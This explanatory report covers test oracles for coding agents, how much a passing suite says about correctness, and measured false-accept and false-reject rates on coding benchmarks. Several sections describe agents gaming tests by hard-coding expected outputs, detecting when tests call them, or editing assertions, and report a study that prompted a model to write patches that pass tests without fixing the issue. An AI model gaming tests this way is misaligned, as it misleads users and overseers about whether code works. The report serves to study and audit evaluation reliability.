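# Test results as ground truth for coding agents, and how that trust breaks

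## What is a test oracle, and where do coding agents depend on one?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and runs tests in a loop to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. An agent starts from a specification, the statement of what the program must do, which may be prose, an issue report or an older program to imitate. The agent cannot determine from the specification alone whether its code is right, but it can run tests. In ordinary use, once the tests pass, the agent stops and reports success to the user. Training can also reinforce the agent for passing tests, so both the report and the training depend on how reliably a pass indicates correct code.

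A very small program shows the difficulty. The specification is the leap-year rule of the Gregorian calendar: a year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year must divide by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 1900 is not. Suppose an agent writes this function and this test:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_2024():
    assert is_leap(2024) == True
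```

The test passes. The function is wrong, because it makes 1900 a leap year.

### An input and a judgment

The test consists of an input, 2024, and a comparison of the output with `True`. That comparison is the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines a test suite as a finite set of pairs (*x*, *o*), where *x* is an input or a sequence of interactions and *o* is an oracle. Either part can be wrong on its own. Here the oracle is correct, since 2024 is a leap year, and the problem is that the inputs include no century year.

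If the agent had called `is_leap(2024)` without checking the result, the test would pass for any function that does not crash. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files that five coding agents had submitted to public projects, and found weak oracles or no explicit oracle in 80.2% of them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because the classification was based on the form of the code. A bare `assert is_leap(2024)` counts as weak, although for a yes-or-no function it is as strict as the version above. An edit to an old test file can also look empty when the assertions are elsewhere in the file. Among newly created files, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but a reviewer still cannot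 assume that a test file in a list of changes checks anything.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of publications from 1978 to 2012, traces the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). The oracle problem is how to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Inputs are easy to generate. A three-line loop can call `is_leap` on every year from 1 to 10,000, but checking the results requires 10,000 correct answers.

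A calendar can serve as the oracle for a program that identifies leap years. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) considers programs that people write because they don't have the answer, such as simulations and long numerical calculations. She points out that a tester can often see that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software tester Michael Bolton quotes this remark in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (DevelopSense, 2015) and gives the example that nobody needs to know the cosine of 72 to reject an answer of 4.2. Bolton concludes that every oracle is fallible and that no number of passing tests can prove a program correct. This is logically true of almost any program with too many inputs to try. How much a pass should raise confidence in a program is a question of probability, which is discussed later.

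Barr and colleagues make the notion exact by comparing the tester's actual oracle, *D*, with the "ground truth", *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. For any observed behaviour *a* of the program, *D* is sound if everything it accepts is truly acceptable, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). Real oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

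These definitions concern single behaviours, but a coding agent works with whole programs and test suites. At that level, the two possible errors are a false accept, where a suite passes a wrong program, and a false reject, where it fails a correct one. Passing the rule-of-four function above is a false accept. Sound oracles do not prevent this error, because every judgment in a suite can be correct while the suite lacks the input that would expose the bug. The suite would cause a false reject if it demanded a particular error message for `is_leap("abc")`, which the specification never mentions.

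### Kinds of oracle

The most common oracle is an expected output, as in `test_2024`. Someone has to know the answer beforehand, and the oracle covers only the cases that person thought of.

A reference program removes the need for known answers. The tester gives the same input to two implementations and compares their outputs; for leap years, the reference could be Python's built-in `calendar.isleap`. In older literature the reference is called a pseudo-oracle, and the comparison is also called differential testing. This comparison can't detect a mistake that both programs share. An earlier version of the same program can also serve as the reference, which is the idea behind regression testing, but this works only if that version was correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) makes this point about EvoSuite and Randoop, which generate tests by recording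 what a program currently does. Such a tool, run on the rule-of-four function, would write a test requiring 1900 to be a leap year.

Properties are relations that must hold whatever the individual answers are, and whether checking one exposes a bug depends on which property the tester picks. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so `is_leap(y)` and `is_leap(y + 400)` must agree. Testers call a relation like this, between several runs of one program, a metamorphic relation. The faulty function satisfies it. But any 400 consecutive years must also contain 97 leap years, and the faulty function fails that check because it counts 100.

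A crash check is an oracle that needs no knowledge of the task, because a program that crashes unexpectedly is nearly always at fault. Howden, in *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* (2008), classes crash checks as "necessity oracles", which can only judge an output "invalid" or "unknown". The faulty `is_leap` doesn't crash on any whole number, so a crash check can only return "unknown" for it. Where none of these oracles is available, a person has to judge the output, which is slow, and that person may also forget the century rule.

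*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent working with several of these at once. A Claude Code agent wrote a small operating system, along with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it, and Monperrus recovered the defects from the complete transcript. Of 113 defects in the system, 45 raised no error. In one, the compiler misread the code for a backspace as the letter b, so typing `build` produced `uild` on the screen. This did not trigger the crash handlers, but a test that compared the screen text with the expected text caught it. Another defect gave the wrong position for array entries, but a test of it kept passing because the same faulty formula was used to write the entries and read them back, so the errors cancelled.

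Another twelve defects were in the oracles themselves. The worst were improvised checks that printed a success line such as `IDENTICAL` after an earlier step had failed. Monperrus calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. The counts come from one session with one model, so they illustrate what can happen but don't establish a general rate.

### Where an agent uses the result

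*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works internally. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that runs the tests. If the model requests a tool, the agent program executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request, and then control returns to the user.

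Coding agents use test results as feedback. If `assert is_leap(1900) == False` fails, the failure message is added to the prompt, and the model can respond to it in its next edit. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends running such a check as many times as needed, so that the agent fixes its mistakes before an engineer sees them.

Coding agents also use the test result to decide when to stop. The loop Bolin describes ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the tests pass. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that it has no other signal unless it has a check it can run. Given a check that returns pass or fail, Claude iterates until it passes, so a weak test suite lets it stop too early.

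A third use is choosing among candidate programs. A developer can have the model write `is_leap` fifty times and keep the version that does best on the tests. Sion and April cite CodeT, which ranks candidate programs by how well they agree with tests that are also generated.

Coding agents also depend on a test oracle during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average reward by making highly rewarded attempts more probable. When the reward comes from tests, the reward *r*(*P*) for a program *P* can be 1 if *P* passes every test and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at `is_leap` and the suite contains only the years 2023 and 2024. Five attempts fail and three pass, but of those three, only one implements the full rule, while the other two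 check only whether the year is divisible by four. The average reward is 3/8, and a common method weights each attempt by its reward minus that average, which gives +5/8 to each attempt that passed and −3/8 to each that failed. Because the suite doesn't include a century year, the two wrong programs get the same positive weight as the right one, and training on this task cannot favour the century rule.

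Training requires many tests, and each one needs an oracle. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a shortcut for programming contest data, which is to run a generated input through one accepted solution and treat its output as correct. A model being trained to write tests can then earn reward for tests that reject many wrong solutions for the wrong reason.

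Optimising against any such measure invites reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure in a way that defeats its purpose. When the measure is a test suite, this report calls it gaming the tests. The two rule-of-four programs are a milder case, since they may be honest mistakes, but the reward is the same for both. Sion and April explain that far more programs pass a finite suite than meet the specification, and the agent has no incentive to distinguish between them.

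Finally, the user relies on the test result as evidence. A developer who cannot read every line looks for the green check mark beside the proposed change. Sion and April object that in a typical workflow the agent writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs and interprets the failures, so the check marks come from the same agent whose work is being checked.

Researchers who want better evidence withhold some tests from the agent. A test is visible if the agent can obtain its result while it works, even if it cannot read the test's source. A hidden suite that returns "failed" on each submission therefore counts as visible, because the agent can adjust and resubmit. Held-out tests come from the same specification, but the agent can neither read nor run them. Sion and April define an "evaluation gap" as the probability that the agent's program passes the visible suite minus the probability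 that it passes the held-out one. Many benchmarks drawn from real projects also include a reference fix, called a gold patch, which is usually the fix that the project's developers merged. For `is_leap`, the gold patch would be the line that adds the century rule. A test that the gold patch fails is suspect, though a program can differ from the gold patch and still be right.

### Five ways the trust breaks

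All five uses assume that a pass goes with a correct program. With `is_leap`, that assumption can fail as follows:

- The suite is incomplete: it tries only 2023 and 2024, and the rule-of-four function passes.
- The suite is wrong: its author forgot the century rule and wrote that 1900 must give `True`, so the correct function fails and the faulty one passes.
- The suite is flaky, meaning that it contains a test that can pass and fail on the same code: this one fetches its list of leap years from a website that sometimes does not answer.
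- The agent games the suite: it writes a function that returns `True` for 2024 and `False` for everything else, or it edits the assertion until it holds.
- An attacker controls the result: someone has tampered with a package that the test run loads, and the screen shows "passed" whatever `is_leap` returns.

If a test suite is incomplete but its oracles are right, its only possible error is a false accept, where incorrect code passes. Gaming the tests aims to produce this error. A wrong or flaky suite can also reject correct code, so an agent that trusts it may spend hours repairing code that already works, or break that code to get a pass. An attacker can cause whichever error is more useful.

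## How much does a passing test suite tell you?

A pass is evidence that a program is correct to the extent that correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. If nearly every program passes a suite, a pass is almost no evidence, even when each test is right. Developers can calculate how much a pass should raise the probability that a program is correct with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

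### The weight of a pass

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a program is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

P(pass | correct) is the probability that a correct program passes the suite. P(pass | wrong), the suite's false-accept rate, is the probability that a wrong program passes. The first divided by the second measures how strongly a pass indicates that the program is correct. If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change the probability that the program is correct.

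Suppose a developer thinks an agent's program has a 0.6 probability of being correct, or odds of 1.5. Of correct programs, 95% pass the test suite, as do 20% of wrong ones. A pass then has a weight of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, which raises the odds to about 7.1 and the probability to 0.88. Equivalently, of 100 such programs, 57 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones pass, so 57 of the 65 passing programs are correct.

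That calculation assumes that the agent writes the program once and then runs the suite. A coding agent usually sees the failures and revises until the suite passes. These revisions fix some wrong programs but make others pass without fixing them. If 90% of the programs that end up wrong pass the suite, the weight falls to 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and the probability after a pass is only 0.61. The developer learns almost nothing from the pass, even though the suite hasn't changed.

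So passing a test suite is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the program was found by searching for one that passes. An agent can search this way without cheating, by repairing code until the tests stop failing or by keeping the best of fifty candidates.

The search can still improve the program. If the failure messages help the agent enough that 80% of its final programs are correct, a program that passes has a 0.81 probability of being correct. The pass itself adds about one percentage point, and the rest of that confidence comes from knowing how well the agent repairs code. A held-out suite would add much more, because the agent has not revised its program to pass it. If that suite accepts 20% of the remaining wrong programs, passing it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95.

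### When few candidates are correct

A pass multiplies the prior odds that a program is correct by the weight of the pass, so the same suite can leave a developer confident on one task and doubtful on another. This matters most when a developer samples many candidates for a hard task, because few of them may be correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found many maths problems that a model solved only rarely in 10,000 attempts.

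Take 10,000 candidate programs and a fairly strict suite that passes 95% of correct programs and only 5% of wrong ones:

| Share of candidates that are correct | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Drawing more candidates does not help with this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the probability that a developer submits a correct program after drawing *N* candidates and picking at random from those that pass. It equals the share of passing programs that are correct, multiplied by the probability that at least one candidate passes. Only the second factor grows with *N*. In the 1% row, ten candidates give a 7% chance of submitting a correct program and a hundred give 16%, after which the chance stops rising.

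Across a mixed set of tasks, a program that passes on the fortieth attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises. They accepted the first program that passed the standard tests and judged it with the much larger HumanEval+ suite. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Attempts are independent of one another, but models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so the later passes come from hard tasks, where correct programs are rare.

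Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often than stronger models' are. Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed (the false-accept rate) ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the suite never rejects correct code. With those false-accept rates, about 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with about 97% of the strong model's. Because the stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, a false-accept rate measured on an older model is likely to be too low for a newer one.

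### A clean run of random tests

Sometimes it is more useful to know how often a program will fail than whether it is perfect. Let θ be the probability that the program fails on an input drawn at random from real use. The probability that *n* independent draws all pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when θ is about 3/*n*, so after *n* passing tests a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred passing tests give a bound of about 3%, and three hundred give about 1%.

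Rare faults take many test runs to detect. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017), a textbook, gives the example of a bug that appears in 10% of runs. Five runs have only a 41% chance of exposing it, and it takes 44 clean runs to be 99% confident that a fix has helped. Being equally confident that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 4,600 clean tests.

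*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Its formulas combine random test results with the distribution of inputs and a prior assumption about the failure rate. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after *n* tests without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% after a hundred tests.

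Both approaches assume that the tests resemble a random sample of real use, but the faulty leap-year function fails at different rates for different users. It only checks whether the year divides by 4, so it is wrong for 75 of the years from 1 to 10,000. A test of 100 years drawn uniformly at random from that range would miss the fault 47% of the time. The function never fails for someone who enters only the birth years of living people, while a historian whose records cover every year from 1700 to 1900 would get wrong answers for three of the 201 years.

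Developers usually choose test cases that seem likely to break the program and rarely sample them at random. Here, the single test `is_leap(1900)` catches the fault every time. A hand-picked suite can therefore be much stronger or much weaker than its size suggests, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to it. The bound also fails if the agent has used the same random draws to repair its program. A lookup table of answers for 300 sampled years would pass all 300 tests, and only fresh draws could be used to estimate its failure rate on other years.

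### Overlapping tests

Multiplying the weights of the individual tests assumes that the tests miss faults independently. Suppose that they do, that correct programs always pass, and that each of five tests passes half of all wrong programs. Then only one wrong program in 32 passes all five, and a program with a prior probability of 0.6 of being correct rises to 0.98 after passing them.

But perhaps half of the wrong programs fail all five tests and the other half pass all five. Half of the wrong programs then pass the whole suite, the same share that passes any single test. Passing all five therefore has a weight of 2, the same as passing one, and raises the probability only to 0.75. For the leap-year function, tests for 2023, 2024, 2025, 2027 and 2028 are close to this case, since none of them involves a century year.

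*B4* (2024) uses generated tests to pick the best of several generated programs. It assumes that, given whether the program and the tests are correct, one pass carries no information about the next. This makes the calculation tractable, but real checks tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar measured this for language models judging maths answers. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93% to 96%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 51% to 53%. The extra judgments did help on a set of hard science questions, so the overlap in errors has to be measured for each kind of task.

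In the extreme case, every possible test has the same blind spot, and *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that no finite suite can then give high enough confidence that a program is correct. For example, the tests might be able to check only return values, while some versions of `is_leap` return the right answers but also write every query to a public log, which the specification forbids. If those versions account for 10% of the total probability of all versions that return the right answers, no number of such tests can raise the probability of correctness above 90%.

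### Coverage and mutation score

Since the number of tests is a poor guide to a suite's strength, developers use other measures. The most common is coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the suite executes. Low coverage is a warning, because a test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the suite is strong. The leap-year function has a single statement, so any one test gives 100% statement coverage, even if it never checks the result.

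Mutation testing measures whether the suite notices faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small change in each, and runs the suite on every copy. Each altered copy is a mutant, and the suite "kills" a mutant by failing on it. Here is the correct function, with five mutants:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

| Change | Which of the tests 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 kill it |
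|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | 2023 and 1900 |
| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `year % 100 == 0` | 2024 and 1900 |
| Delete everything after `year % 4 == 0` | 1900 |
| Delete `or year % 400 == 0` | 2000 |
| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `year % 100 > 0` | None, because the behaviour is identical |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. It is called an equivalent mutant and should not count. The mutation score is the share of the other mutants that the suite kills. Tests for 2023 and 2024 score 50%, and adding 1900 and then 2000 raises the score to 75% and then 100%, though statement coverage is 100% in all three cases.

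Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied larger programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built 31,000 suites for five Java programs by drawing tests at random from the developers' own suites, then compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. The two usually rose together, but larger suites have more of both. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation dropped to low or moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions, predicted the share of mutants killed no better than statement coverage did.

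This study measured effectiveness with mutants, so it doesn't show whether a suite that kills mutants also catches real bugs. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, comparing the test suite with and without a test that exposed each fault. Adding the test raised the mutation score in 75% of the comparisons and statement coverage in only 46%. For 73% of the faults, the exposing test also killed at least one additional mutant. Another 10% would have needed better mutation tools. The remaining 17%, mostly wrong algorithms, didn't resemble any plausible small change to the code.

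Later work disputed how well mutation score predicts real fault detection. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, held suite size fixed, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done, and found only a weak correlation between the two. But the suites with the highest scores still caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

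In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath, Holmes, Just and colleagues argue that holding suite size fixed makes these correlations misleading. At a given size, nearly all random suites may catch a particular fault, or nearly none may, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. In one case 91% of the suites caught the fault, so even a perfect predictor could not have had a correlation above 0.56.

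Chen and colleagues instead built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage or, in a separate run, killed a new mutant. They compared suites of equal size on 231 real faults, and both methods beat random selection. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the suite had covered everything it could. After that, tests that killed more mutants kept finding more faults. The best strategy was to use coverage first and then mutants.

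Despite this dispute, a developer can use coverage to find untested code, but should look at the mutation score before trusting a pass. All these studies used Java programs whose tests were written mostly by people or by older test-generation tools, so they don't show how well either measure predicts the faults that coding agents leave in code.

Mutation testing cannot check for a missing rule, because it only alters code that exists. The faulty function's only line is `return year % 4 == 0`, which leaves out the rule for century years. The tests for 2023 and 2024 kill the obvious mutants, such as those that replace `==` with `!=` or 4 with 5, so the suite looks strong even though it tests no century years.

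### Estimating the unknown numbers

The worked examples took their probabilities as given. In practice a developer knows none of them and has to estimate each one.

P(pass | correct) is the easiest to estimate, because the developer can run programs already known to be correct, such as the gold patch. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark for reviving old software, shows why this is worth doing. Building and auditing the benchmark's checks revealed 28 defects, of which 24 denied credit to correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the benchmark's creators had first blamed the model. But one reference program is a small sample, and a different correct program may still fail.

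A developer can estimate the prior probability that the program is correct from the agent's record on similar tasks, if someone later established which of those programs were right. Iyengar formalises this as a pilot in which the developer labels a few dozen samples per task on some tasks, then uses the estimated rates to plan for others. On programming-contest tasks with real tests, the pilot led to choices within about one percentage point of the best available. Its forecasts of the success rate were less accurate, with the largest errors averaging between 3 and 9 points depending on the budget. Such a pilot is better for choosing between options than for estimating how likely a given program is to be right, and the developer has to repeat it when the model changes.

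P(pass | wrong) is the hardest to estimate. The share of mutants that survive gives a first estimate, so a mutation score of 80% suggests 0.2. That is probably too low, because agents misread requirements as well as make small slips, and they have often already revised their code against the suite. For a better estimate, the developer can take programs the agent delivers after its usual revisions, use held-out tests or careful review to identify the wrong ones, and calculate the share of those that passed the visible suite. Published measurements, which the next section covers, can supply a starting value.

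A single false-accept rate is too coarse when the tests themselves may be wrong. *BACE* (2026), a method that improves generated programs and generated tests together, uses separate probabilities for wrong code passing a valid test, correct code passing a broken test, and wrong code passing a broken test. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives a condition under which passing generated tests raises confidence in the code. Each test's assertion must be valid with probability above 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the suite's average branch coverage. At 80% coverage, that threshold is about 0.56. The formula uses coverage as a proxy for the ability to catch faults, which the Java studies give reason to doubt, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the code and its tests reflect the same misunderstanding.

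A developer without a good estimate of P(pass | wrong) can try a range of values. If the prior is again 0.6 and 95% of correct programs pass, a pass raises the probability that the program is correct to 0.97 when P(pass | wrong) is 0.05, but only to 0.61 when it is 0.9. Changes in P(pass | correct) affect this result much less. With P(pass | wrong) at 0.2, lowering P(pass | correct) from 0.95 to 0.7 only reduces the probability from 0.88 to 0.84. If a developer has time to measure only one of these rates, it is more useful to measure how often the agent's wrong programs pass.

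## How often do test suites accept wrong code or reject correct code?

Researchers measured false accepts well before coding agents existed. Automated repair tools such as GenProg edited a faulty program repeatedly until it passed its test suite. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools. It found that the overwhelming majority were wrong and that most amounted to deleting functionality. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) gave repair tools one test suite and checked their patches against another that the tools had not seen. Patches often passed the first suite but failed the second, a problem the paper called overfitting.

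Test suites have also accepted wrong code written by language models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which gave the HumanEval exercises about 80 times as many tests. Models' scores fell by as much as 29%.

### Attacking the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task gives the agent an issue report from a real Python project and grades its patch with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks would accept a wrong patch.

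Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose gold patch failed, which left 49 tasks from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches, each in its task's own software environment, and 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

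A model that tries to write a wrong patch can still write a right one, so Rajan compared every passing patch with the gold patch. Five had the same text, ignoring spacing and similar trivia. For the other 20, a second model wrote scripts that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each script on both versions, running it twice on the gold patch to discard inputs whose results vary from run to run. Two of the 20 patches behaved identically to the gold patch, and 18 did not. For three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch matched the gold patch in text or behavior. The tests for the other 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the 49, accepted a patch that behaves differently.

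Some of the 18 patches returned a fixed value that the test expected. Others detected that a test was calling them, or handled only the names and inputs in the tests. The rest looked more like ordinary incomplete fixes, and a few might be acceptable alternatives. A person read all the patches and found a clear hack on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. The difference showed up on an input that the issue mentions in only 4 tasks.

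Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, beat 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. The tests were the same, so such rates depend on the attacker as much as on the suite. No person read these patches. The difference appeared on an input stated in the issue for 21.8% of the tasks, which is the safer figure to use for real bugs.

The comparison with the gold patch was essential. When Rajan withheld the 30-line excerpt, the attacker no longer knew which fix to avoid, and 28 of its 91 supposed exploits that passed the tests were the gold fix. Either the shortest passing patch is often the right one, or the model remembered the fix from training. The share of tasks the attacker beat fell to 32.0%.

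These percentages don't measure how likely a wrong patch is to pass. Sonnet 4 needed only one success per task, and just 18 of its 127 patches, about 14%, both passed and differed from the gold patch. An agent trying to fix the bug will also make different mistakes from one trying to fool the tests.

Rajan examined the results of 134 public submissions to the benchmark to look for an effect on ordinary agents. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap exists because some tasks are nearly impossible to pass by any route, honest or not. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared exploitable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a modest difference remained (*p* = 0.014).

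### Wrong code that had already passed

Rajan examined training data to find out what test suites have accepted in practice, rather than what they would accept under attack. The data came from SWE-smith, a project that plants bugs in Python code and has agents repair them. The project released 5,016 records of agents at work, which its developers had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each record because the final patch passed its tests.

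Rajan recovered 3,973 patches, set aside the 7% that matched the gold patch, and tested one of the remaining patches per task in 12 projects. That gave 873 usable results:

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by the first model review | 60 | 6.9% |

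Over half of the 169 were harmless differences, such as in ordering or formatting, and in 15 of those the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A second model, which did not see the first review, agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and flagged 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases, and models from one family wrote the test scripts and did all the reviewing. Similar checks of two other public training sets found 5.4% and 2.3% wrong. A later section covers whether such examples harm the model that learns from them.

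*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 8,862 submissions from newer and stronger models, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini, on five benchmarks. Of these, 4,487 had passed. For each pass, an auditing agent split the task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the submission might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the gold patch passed it and the submission failed it. A second agent then checked, without consulting the gold patch, that the description asks for the tested behaviour.

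TestJack refuted 1,545 of the passes, or 34.4%. In one case, the task was to make a music server store album artwork locations in its database. The agent's patch added the field to the program but never created the database column, so the server could not save anything. The benchmark's only graded test checked whether a folder scan finds an image file, which the patch did correctly.

Some requirements are only implied, and it would be unfair to fail an agent for not guessing them. Yao and colleagues used the models' submissions to judge what a reader could infer. They attributed the omission of an unstated requirement to the task description, and still counted the submission as a pass, if more than half of the models with passing submissions skipped that requirement. This rule is sensible but imperfect, since models can misread a task in the same way or skip work because it goes unchecked.

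Adding tests in advance, as EvalPlus did, caught few of these failures. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS, which strengthens a suite without using any submitted patches, on three of the benchmarks. It caught 9.9% of the patches that TestJack had refuted. Many of the faults depended on how a particular agent wrote its patch.

### Correct code that fails

A suite that misses bugs can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a capable person.

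The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only one implementation can pass. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before the tests start.

Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that their descriptions left out. In one task, a developer had fixed three bugs in a single change to the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

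The 59.4% applies to 138 tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and false rejects are most likely among such tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the auditors didn't check the other 362.

When tests require something that nobody could infer from the task description, a pass is evidence that the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

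OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that recommendation within months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. That figure is not purely a false-reject rate, because "broken" includes tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

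### What the repairs changed

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the same benchmark. Agents looked for defects, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the agents' reports and correcting instructions. To check a corrected instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

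| Main defect | Error it tends to cause | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading code or environment decides the result | False reject | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | False reject | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | False reject | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | False accept | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
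| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

Together these are 66% of the original tasks, but that figure is not an error rate. Most of the 228 repairs in the top row narrowed a script that ran far more tests than needed. This removes a risk of false rejects, whether or not a correct patch had ever failed because of the extra tests.

Some of the rejections were certainly false. In 44 runs by two models, the old grading code could not install its tests because the agent had edited a data file that the tests replace, so it scored the patch as a failure. After the repairs, the best system solved 99.4% of the tasks, and each task was solved by at least one system.

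Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests in a sample of 100 repaired tasks, and succeeded on 23. The repair had mostly dealt with tests that reject correct code. Dan and colleagues' engineers did not write new tests, so when they noticed that a suite was too weak, they nearly always discarded the task. The weak suites they missed remained.

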